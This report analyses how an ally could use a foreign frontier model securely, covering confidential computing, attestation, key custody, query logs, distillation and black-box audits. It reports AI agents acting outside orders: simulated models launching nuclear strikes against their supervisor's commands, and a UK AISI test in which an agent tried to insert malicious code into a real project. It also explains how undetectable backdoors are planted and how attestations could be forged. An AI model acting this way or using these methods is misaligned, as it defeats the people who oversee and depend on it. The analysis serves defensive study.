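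The supplier first encrypts the model file, then builds and signs a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) to run the model. The partner receives both. It can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without the key. A thief could still keep a copy in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption years later. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) lists this risk among its threats.

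At this stage the partner has more to fear than the supplier, because the supplier's software will handle every query in readable form and could secretly record the queries or send them home. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious virtual machine from the supplier among the dangers that the design does not cover. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic therefore propose letting every party audit the source code. The audit would not reveal the model, because the software is only a loader and contains no secrets of its own. The auditors must also confirm that the delivered program matches the code they read. The most direct way is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the same code separately and checks that the resulting files are identical.

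NVIDIA's plan is less demanding. It lets the supplier keep its source code private, on the view that signed software and agreed rules for networks and logs are enough in practice. NVIDIA accepts that some high-assurance customers may need a source review or an outside audit, and a defence ministry would surely be one of them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software behind its own sealed service so that independent auditors can check it for leaks (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The partner also controls the cables, so it can keep the software on an isolated network, where even hidden code could not send queries to the supplier.

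Next, the partner's technicians start the virtual machine, which creates a risk for the supplier. They could load altered software that copies out the weights, use old firmware with a known flaw, or leave the accelerator's protection switched off. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a check that should detect any of these. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine returns signed measurements of the processor, the accelerator and the software. Because the response is bound to that number, the technicians cannot record a good one and replay it later. The verifier compares the measurements with an agreed list and rejects anything that does not match.

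This check can fail if the measurements omit a setting that changes what the program does, because a technician can then alter that setting and still pass. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cites an audit of WhatsApp's sealed AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurements as a source of weaknesses. The supplier also has to remove a version from the approved list whenever researchers find a flaw in it, or an attacker can deliberately start that version.

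Tools for tying weights to approved hardware are still at an early stage. The company OPAQUE published an open standard for this in September 2026, but the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

If the measurements match, a key manager sends the decryption key into the protected memory over an encrypted channel. Anyone who can edit the key manager's rules can release the key to an ordinary computer, so it matters who runs it. NVIDIA puts the key manager in the customer's building, under rules that the supplier sets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this placement breaks the guarantee if only software rules protect the key, because whoever hosts the key manager could bypass them. The supplier could instead run it on its own premises, or build it into the trusted execution environment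 so that the key never exists anywhere else. A third company could also operate it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses products from one, Fortanix, and says that others could replace it.

Keeping the key manager in the supplier's country lets the supplier watch every key release, but the partner's model may not restart after a power cut if the connection between the two countries is down. Putting the key manager in the partner's building avoids that dependence but gives spies a second target there. In either location, a supplier that can disable the key has an off switch, because NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that the model fail to start when the key is disabled.

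Once the software has the key, it decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts taking queries. The technicians could try to read that memory or attach debugging tools. The hardware blocks these tools, encrypts data that leaves the accelerator and turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is doing. Some information can still leak. On the H100, for example, the timing of memory transfers could reveal some information, according to elsiejang1, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such indirect leaks.

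The answers leave through the partner's own gateway, and the partner decides which to keep. The supplier can no longer watch for misuse, so it has to put any safety filters inside the sealed software, where the partner cannot remove them.

### Knowing which model is inside

The partner can use the same attestation to check which model it has. If the measurements include a hash of the weights, the partner can compare it with the supplier's published commitment each time the machine starts. The software then stays fixed, so the supplier cannot swap the model even for a single important query in wartime. This check takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it does not protect against harmful behaviour already trained into the weights.

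*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that also ties each answer to the model's test results. The prototype works in three stages.

1. The supplier can load its model into a trusted execution environment, which compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
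2. The supplier loads the encrypted model into a fresh environment, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that runs them. The environment runs the test, then publishes the score in a public log with a signed statement naming the exact model and test.
3. A user sends an encrypted prompt to the model in another such environment. The answer comes back with a signed statement that binds together the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

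The user can look up the statement in the log and confirm that the audited model wrote this answer, without seeing the weights or the test questions. The questions also stay hidden from the supplier, which could otherwise train the model on them. A military partner could therefore run a classified test on a foreign model. If an answer later proved harmful, the user could take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

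The prototype ran the small, 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, with each weight compressed to 4 bits. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no accelerator, so an ordinary processor did all the calculation. The researchers gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, a summarisation task and ToxicChat, which checks for abusive or harmful replies.

| | Sealed processor | Same number of cores, unsealed | Unsealed accelerator, 16-bit model |
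|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The sealed version cost about 48 times as much as the accelerator. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the unsealed processor with the accelerator. Most of the difference in cost comes from using a processor instead of an accelerator. Sealing slowed the processor by only about 10 per cent and made it 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. They expected a version on protected accelerators to have an overhead as small as five times, and NVIDIA now promises a much lower overhead for its racks. The prototype shows that the chain of signed statements works, but gives little idea of what it would cost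 for a leading model.

Everyone in this scheme has to trust the maker of the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each user can rely on the statement from the maker it trusts most. But every platform then holds the weights and the secret test, and an attacker needs to break only one platform to steal both.

### When the partner owns the building

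NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur's earlier white paper covers "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. A government can mount sophisticated attacks because it has laboratories and specialists, and it can take as long as it likes in its own building. Researchers have published physical attacks on chips of this kind, and Gloria Z expects such attacks to be relatively easy for a state that holds the machines.

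The operator can also cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the model. This would be a serious weakness in a rented cloud, but here the operator is the partner, so it would only cut off its own access to the model.

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2024. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels, the lowest of which should stop amateurs. Level 4 should withstand leading cyber-capable institutions and level 5 the most capable states, and RAND recommends these two for models with dangerous capabilities. The experts it consulted agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing. As elsiejang1 summarises the report, level 4 requires that:

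- the trusted execution environment include protection against physical attack;
- the key to the weights originate inside that environment and never leave it;
- the environment run only signed code that auditors have examined, and release nothing but the model's answers.

By its own account, NVIDIA's 2026 plan does not meet the first requirement. As published, it does not meet the second either, because the supplier creates the key outside and stores it in a separate key manager. A partner and a supplier could meet the third by agreeing on an audit. Physical protection is therefore the main thing missing for a government-grade deployment, and RAND noted in 2024 that accelerators lacked it.

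How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. In a friendly country, the most likely thief is a technician working for a foreign intelligence service. Guards, cameras and locked cages leave this person little time alone with the machine, and the partner has good reason to provide them. Sealed hardware adds a lot of protection against the technician, who can no longer copy the weights with an administrator's password. It adds much less against the partner's own government after a hostile change of leadership, or against an army that captures the building, because the attacker would then control the guards.

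In a definition quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to make an attack so difficult that it is not economically or logically worthwhile. That is a sensible aim for company records, but a model that cost a billion dollars to train would justify a very expensive attack, and a successful attacker would have the weights permanently. If, for illustration, each sealed site had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one of ten sites losing them in a given year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. A cautious supplier could keep its newest model at home and seal only older ones abroad, but the partner would then get a less capable model.

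### When the chip maker is under the supplier state's law

The partner, by contrast, controls the building, but all its evidence about what is running there comes from a chip it did not make. For an ally of the United States, the chip maker is probably subject to the same government as the supplier. NVIDIA's accelerators run only firmware NVIDIA has signed. They also need a protected processor from Intel or AMD, which are American too.

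A manufacturer that can certify a chip's key can, in principle, produce a valid attestation for software that isn't running, without having the chip. The American government could order a company to do this, or to sign altered firmware, and forbid it to tell anyone. There is no public evidence that this has happened with AI chips. But the partner wants proof that doesn't depend on the supplier state's good faith, and an attestation from an American chip can't provide that.

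Altered firmware threatens the accuracy of the answers more than the partner's secrets. To leak queries, it would need a way to send them out, and the partner can close off the network. It could much more easily report a false hash for the weights or change selected answers while the partner continued to see a valid attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs of the most important answers would help, since the partner could check them on a computer from any maker.

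Outside experts cannot easily verify the hardware's protections by examining it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to work out how the H100 generation's protection works. NVIDIA had not published full specifications, so the researchers had to piece the design together from scattered sources.

Gloria Z regards this lack of auditability as the biggest problem with trusted execution environments in AI governance. Her essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent the institute's view. Under a treaty in which rival states inspect each other's data centres, she thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable. Hidden back doors are plausible when national security is at stake,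 and sending an inspector to the factory doesn't remove the need for trust, because everyone then has to trust the inspector.

Some of the critique matters less between allies. Under a treaty, a country might show inspectors a thousand compliant machines and train a forbidden model on ten others, and the attestations would not reveal it. Gloria Z calls this a gaping hole. But a partner that only wants to know what is answering its own queries has to check every machine that serves it and no others, which is a much smaller task. The supplier needs to know only that each machine holding its weights is sealed. The objections about physical access and manufacturers' keys still apply in full.

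Gloria Z is nevertheless fairly optimistic and describes the security problems as numerous but fixable. Many of them, such as software bugs and incomplete measurements, have known remedies. Commercial demand for private AI also pays for much of the work, although companies gain little from defending their products against the most determined states. There is no settled solution to the makers' control of the keys, but Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs, which anybody can inspect, will help. Two such projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already provide designs for the small security component on which a chip's other guarantees depend, and some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

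### Tamper-resistant enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the British government research agency ARIA, proposes hardware called flexHEG that would address both sides' worries. Each accelerator, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it and block whatever broke the agreed rules.

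If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of every secret inside, including the key for signing statements. The owners could choose a version that also permanently disables the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely. The design would be fully open to reassure the partner, and experts from both countries could take random samples apart to check that they matched it. The partner would then depend less on the accelerator's maker, because a chip that both sides had inspected would control everything entering and leaving.

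Petrie and colleagues describe one use of flexHEG devices that is almost exactly what an ally would want. A leading developer could place its model on another state's devices, giving that state "irrevocable private black box access". The developer could be confident that the state had not copied the model or removed its safeguards.

Only parts of this exist. Trusted execution environments, locks, seals and cameras are on sale, and engineers could develop available open designs into a guarantee processor. Nobody has yet shown an enclosure for AI accelerators that can resist a state, and in 2025 there was no technical standard for one. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that very strong physical security could take several years. As a first step, they suggest putting the checks into the network card of an existing server and relying on simple sensors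 that wipe the machine's memory. This would make theft by a technician harder but would probably not stop a government with time to study the server.

The proposal also leaves a difficult choice about who signs updates. Guarantee processors might have to block the accelerator unless they receive new firmware about every three months, because a device that can't be updated will eventually have a known flaw. But if the supplier state alone signs the updates, it can shut down the partner's model by withholding one, so the access is no longer irrevocable. Petrie and colleagues allow for updates that need the signatures of several states. A partner whose signature was required could refuse a harmful change, but it would still need the supplier state's agreement for the next security fix.

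## What queries and answers reveal to each side

A partner that runs a sealed model in its own building can keep its queries there. If the supplier hosts the model instead, its machines must have every query in readable form to answer it. The supplier also takes a risk, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model to behave similarly. A measure that helps keep the queries secret can make it harder to keep the model secret, and vice versa.

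### What a supplier can learn from its users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows in detail how much a company can learn from requests to its model, Claude. A weapons cell in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. A researcher linked to Chinese military institutions built software for suppressing air defences, then set its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot batteries. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users, and it shares such findings with authorities where it sees fit.

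These users were adversaries, but an ally's staff would give away the same kinds of facts. A planner who asks how to cover a gap in a radar network tells the supplier where the gap is. When a model finds a flaw in military software, its answer describes a way to break in that works until somebody installs a fix. The ally can replace names and coordinates with invented ones before sending a query, which helps with routine staff work. It helps much less with software, because the model needs the real code to find the flaw.

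A partner has a second reason to check which model answers it, because model substitution can expose its queries to a company it has never dealt with. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. The requests included surveillance data from hundreds of cameras, some outside military sites, submitted by a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, did the same with requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

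The supplier state can ask or compel the company to share what it knows. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can obtain data that an American provider possesses or controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. Choosing a server location therefore gives an ally limited protection. OpenAI lets customers choose a region for their stored text, but in Britain, Canada and Japan it offers local storage without local processing. Account details and usage statistics can leave the region whichever one the customer chooses. A sudden rise in traffic from one headquarters, for example, might be informative even to someone who cannot read the text.

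### Four ways of keeping logs

The supplier wants a log of queries and answers because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The Yemeni cell, for example, split its work between sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Logs also help the partner detect stolen access keys, because an unusual pattern of requests is one of the few signs of such a theft. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

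| Who keeps the log | Detecting misuse | Later audit | What an order to the supplier could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Strongest, across sessions and accounts | Possible until the supplier deletes the log, if the partner trusts it not to alter anything | Readable text |
| Partner | Automated, but weak if the partner itself is the one misusing the model | Possible, if the supplier can tell whether the partner has altered the log | Alerts, and perhaps text that the supplier's software can reach |
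| Either, sealed under two keys | Automated, before sealing or inside protected hardware | Reliable record, but either side can refuse to open it | Encrypted text and one of the two keys |
| Nobody | One request at a time | None | No stored text |

None of these options prevents the supplier state from ordering a company to copy new queries as they arrive. Only sealed processing protects against this, and only as far as the hardware allows.

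**Supplier-held logs** are the usual arrangement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires logs for its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days, and longer for safety investigations or where the law requires it. Some users don't trust this arrangement. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private questions. A defence ministry with classified test questions would have the same objection. Thirty days is also short for an audit, since a dispute over a bad answer may begin months later.

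**Partner-held logs** leave the stored queries and answers with the partner instead of the supplier. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores the text in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a moving window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords and sends alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. This works well against a thief or a rogue employee, but if a partner government decided to misuse the model, the alerts would go to that same government. OpenAI's version gives the supplier slightly more information because it also sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert.

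The text is less private than "customer-controlled" suggests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the supplier's software has to decrypt the text to search it, whoever owns the storage. The storage services Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all subject to American law. An ally that wanted to escape that law would need its own data centre and its own copy of the detection software. The partner, however, could edit the log before an audit. The supplier could guard against this by keeping a hash of each day's entries, which would expose any later change.

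**A sealed log that opens only with both sides' consent** can be made by encrypting each entry with the partner's key and then encrypting the result with the supplier's key, so nobody can read it without both. The encryption has to happen inside protected hardware, or the supplier could keep a readable copy. No published service works quite this way. OpenAI comes closest with an option to store the log encrypted under keys that the customer controls, so reading it requires one side's keys instead of both. Its terms rule out human review unless the law requires it, and an ally would want to know how OpenAI could carry out such a review without the ally's key. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties with such designs.

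The dual lock on the log is most likely to fail during a dispute, because the side with something to hide can withhold its key. The two governments could give a third key to an overseer and let any two of the three open the log. The inspection rules would cover who may then read it.

**Keeping no log** gives the best protection against later demands for data. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their conversations. But keeping no log also protects people who misuse the model. Anthropic found a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide virology requests made by researchers, some at military institutions, in countries where Claude is not sold. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator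 returned within days.

Without any record, a partner could not prove that it had received a harmful answer, and the supplier could not disprove a false accusation. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, and Anthropic currently offers it for its newest general models only as a temporary measure.

For an ally, the most workable arrangement is probably to keep the log in its own data centre, while the supplier holds hashes of it and automated detection runs inside sealed hardware. The supplier would lose some ability to detect misuse by the ally's government. A supplier state that cannot accept that risk will want the dual lock, and should expect the ally to use its veto.

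### How much of a model its answers carry away

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is an ordinary technique. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how companies use it to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. The practice is disputed when outsiders do it without permission. Toner (2026) told the United States Senate that there is strong evidence Chinese companies are doing this to American models.

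Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and it detected campaigns by six other Chinese companies. It is harder to establish how much ability those exchanges transferred. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study of a small DeepSeek model, whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training only on 800,000 example answers from the company's most powerful model. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model, with no supplier trying to stop it, and one mathematics test is weak evidence of how much ability copying would transfer in intelligence analysis or cyber defence.

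Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. General reasoning improves too, so a copy can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even if the examples hardly touch on those subjects. The original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for these gains and has a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

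Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. On that estimate, millions of stolen answers keep Chinese developers a few months closer to the American frontier. This is one analyst's figure, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that test scores cannot separate copied ability from China's own engineering.

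Some people consider the danger decisive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, says that China is "in effect, stealing the weights". Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that American military superiority now depends on having better models, and that export controls on chips are not enough when rivals can learn from the models' answers. If a coming model promised a breakthrough, he would give American forces exclusive use of it for a period before its public release, so allies would presumably have to wait.

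Others expect copying to help a rival stay close behind but not take the lead. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company from distilling other firms' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can close the gap but is unlikely to let a company surpass the original.

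Both camps broadly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a few months matter. For the choice between access and weights, the view that distillation is a limited threat is stronger. A thief with the weights has the whole model at once, while a distiller needs its own base model, a lot of computing power and new answers whenever the original improves, which the supplier can cut off. But for a narrow skill such as finding software flaws, a six-month-old imitation may be good enough to do serious harm, so black-box access does not fully withhold the model's capabilities.

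A supplier also cannot rely on Shevlane's suggestion of capping the number of queries when its customer is very large, because a cap low enough to stop a copier would also stop an alliance from doing its work. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took an illustrative 10,000 tokens, the total would be 8 billion tokens. NATO has used up to 300 billion in a month, though nothing suggests that it is copying anything.

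Outsiders could obtain a model's answers even through a trustworthy ally. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, so anyone who wanted its answers would have to get them through a partner. SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from Claude's users. A partner's log would be more valuable because it would contain both military secrets and millions of training examples. Whoever keeps such a log should delete what they no longer need and guard the rest almost as carefully as model weights.

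Suppliers can make copying harder. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's recent measures have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent, but may cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic doubts that the effect will last. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) told the British government that nobody can fully prevent extraction through an interface.

### When checking the model helps to copy it

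Token probabilities contain more information about a model than its words do, so they help both an auditor trying to detect a compressed or altered model and someone trying to copy it. If a model gives one answer a probability of 70 per cent and a plausible alternative 20 per cent, a student model trained on both numbers learns how likely the original is to give each answer. MindStudio explains that the student learns much faster this way than from the correct answer alone. A supplier that withholds the probabilities makes its model harder to copy, but also makes it harder for an auditor to tell an honest service from a dishonest one.

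The partner loses less than it might seem if the supplier restricts access to token probabilities. It would need a reference copy of the model to interpret them properly, and it doesn't have one. Without one, it could send the same prompts every month and look for changes, but the supplier might recognise the prompts. A small ration of probabilities would be enough for such spot checks. The tests by Karvonen and colleagues needed between 300 and 5,000 tokens to detect compression, while the DeepSeek example involved billions. At 5,000 tokens a day, collecting 8 billion would take more than 4,000 years. Even if the probabilities made each example a thousand times as useful, collecting enough would still take more than four years.

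The partner can check its answers without seeing the model's probabilities if a trusted third party replays them on a reference copy inside the supplier's building and reports only whether they match. Replaying takes little computation, but the third party has to see the prompts. If the partner withholds its most secret prompts, nobody checks the answers that a hostile supplier state would be most likely to alter. Cleared staff from the partner's own country could do the work, though the supplier would then have foreign officials next to its weights. The comparison could also run in sealed hardware that releases only the verdict, but then it would again matter who made the chip.

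A zero-knowledge proof needs no such person and reveals neither the weights nor the probabilities. Proving an answer takes about fifty times the computation of an ordinary request, so proving one answer in a thousand would add 5 per cent to the supplier's computing load. The proof gives the partner no extra secrecy, because the supplier still reads the query.

If proofs are made after the event, the supplier may also have to keep a record of the token scores until the partner asks for a proof. That record contains the probabilities the supplier wants to hide and reveals much of the answer the partner wants to hide. The dual lock fits well here, because the partner could store the record under both sides' keys, and the two sides would open an entry only inside the protected hardware that produces the proof. At the kilobyte per token that Guo and colleagues report, NATO's busiest month would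 fill at most 300 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

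## Testing how a model behaves without seeing inside it

Even if a partner knows exactly which model it is using, it has to find out three things to decide whether to rely on the answers: whether the model does the partner's tasks well, whether it fails safely, and whether it has hidden behaviour that favours someone else. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a supplier could train a model to be excellent at finding software flaws but to overlook one particular flaw.

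### Performance on the partner's own tasks

Black-box access is mostly enough to test a model's performance. The partner collects tasks with known answers, sends them to the model and counts the errors. The partner can include secret tasks if it runs them in sealed hardware, as the Cambridge prototype did with encrypted questions.

Making the tasks resemble a war is the hard part. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025), military AI can perform much worse when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. The paper is about AI that selects targets or advises on lethal force. In one of its examples, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests misidentifies them in the desert. In another, developers train a system on many landscapes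 but test it only in temperate Europe. The system may then do badly in the tropics or East Asia, because the developers keep adjusting it until it works well where they test it.

An ally cannot simply adopt the supplier state's test results, because its terrain, equipment and languages differ. Its own staff are best placed to write tests that cover these differences, and they can write and run them without the weights. However, the results hold only for the version tested, so the ally has to test again after every update, and no set of tasks can fully represent a future war.

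### Failing safely

Two models with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, because one may flag its uncertainty so that a user can check, while the other may act on a wrong guess before anyone has time to. Tests for this put a model in a difficult situation and record what it does. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises two experiments with simulated crises. In the earlier one, five models, including GPT-4, acted as national decision-makers, and all five tended to escalate. In the later one, some of the twelve newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results don't predict how a current one would behave, but a partner with black-box access could run similar simulations on a current model.

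In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that examines leading models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an agent took unsanctioned action in ten runs and, in the most serious case, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

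The agents' actions alone revealed this failure, which is a point in favour of behavioural testing. But the institute had turned off the filters against cyber misuse, and a partner with access only to the finished service cannot do that. Casper and colleagues point out that testers with black-box access cannot study a system's filters separately from the model. If a service's safety depends mostly on its filters, the partner needs to know what the model does when they fail. It should therefore ask to test an unfiltered version on an isolated network.

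### The dispute over black-box audits

Two 2024 papers seem to disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the necessary minimum.

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can prove there are none without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

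Inside access gives an auditor better tools. Gradients show which small changes to an input make a failure more likely, so the auditor can search for failures systematically. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model does not normally show. Activations can reveal what information the model uses. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and judge whether they look biased, but one with access to activations can check whether they distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to either group. A partner could similarly check whether a model distinguishes requests made by the partner's ministry from those made by the supplier state.

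Testers without a model's weights can partly make up for this by searching for harmful inputs on an open model, whose internals they can inspect, and then trying the same inputs on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the finished model. They conclude that an auditor can learn how the system will behave only from the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Auditors should therefore at least be able to query it. Queries also require few resources, work the same way on every model and can test situations that have not arisen yet. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always sufficient, but they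 consider full access to the development process often unnecessary.

Both papers agree that queries can miss things and that more access gives more evidence, but they disagree about how far to trust query results. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Casper and colleagues warn that such results can mislead, and that a poor audit can be worse than none because it creates unjustified trust. The guarantee is reasonable for a program that handles tests and real requests in the same way, but much weaker for a model that can recognise a test, as recent models often can.

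Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide when queries are enough, by treating an audit as a statistical test of whether a model stays within an agreed limit. The auditor starts by presuming either that the model complies or that it doesn't, and gives up that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong. The supplier has no reason to disclose anything if the auditor presumes compliance, but has to help prove compliance if the auditor presumes the opposite. A defence ministry should therefore presume that the model doesn't comply, since the ministry bears the consequences of a mistake.

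The evidence it needs then depends on the limit. Suppose the model may fail on at most 1 per cent of a defined set of tasks. As with random checks for model substitution, about 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure let the partner reject the presumption with a 5 per cent risk of error. Now suppose the limit applies to the worst answer the model could give:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, over every input x in a set S.

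Here ℓ measures the harm done by the answer f(x), and η is the most harm the partner will tolerate. The answer to a single untested input can exceed this limit, so queries can show that the model stays within it only if they cover every input in the set. For worst cases, Cen and Alur's own method therefore supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion. Queries can measure average performance on routine staff work, but a hidden preference for another government is a worst case, because it may appear in only one answer.

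### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

Arms inspectors can often rely on a physical signal. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security notes that model weights give off no comparable signal.

A mathematical result makes the problem harder still. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who has a model trained by somebody else. It defines a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly, so that the model gives a different answer. The paper's theorem for black-box access is as follows.

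**If strongly unforgeable digital signature schemes exist, then every training procedure has a corresponding backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.**

Black-box undetectable means that no efficient test based only on queries can tell the altered model from a clean one. More exactly, let A be any test that runs in polynomial time, h a clean model and h̃ a backdoored one. Then

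|Pr[A reports a backdoor in h] − Pr[A reports a backdoor in h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter n grows. Non-replicable means that seeing altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. The assumption about signatures holds if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

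The construction adds a small checking circuit to a model. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model and gives the answer the attacker wants. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature. A simpler version without signatures shows why testers would almost never trigger the backdoor by chance. It checks n conditions, each of which an input meets with probability one half, so an input meets all of them with probability 2^(−n), or about 1 in 3 × 10^38 for n = 128.

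An auditor with the weights might find this circuit, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a stronger theorem for a narrower case, random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case even for quantum computers, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect, even with the weights and training data. The attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. However, anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the backdoor's key.

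These theorems show that a clean test record cannot rule out a backdoor. They do not show that any existing model has one, or that a supplier would risk planting one. The theorems apply to models that classify an input or return a single number. The proof for examiners with full access does not cover large language models, although researchers built a cryptographic backdoor directly into a language model's weights in 2024.

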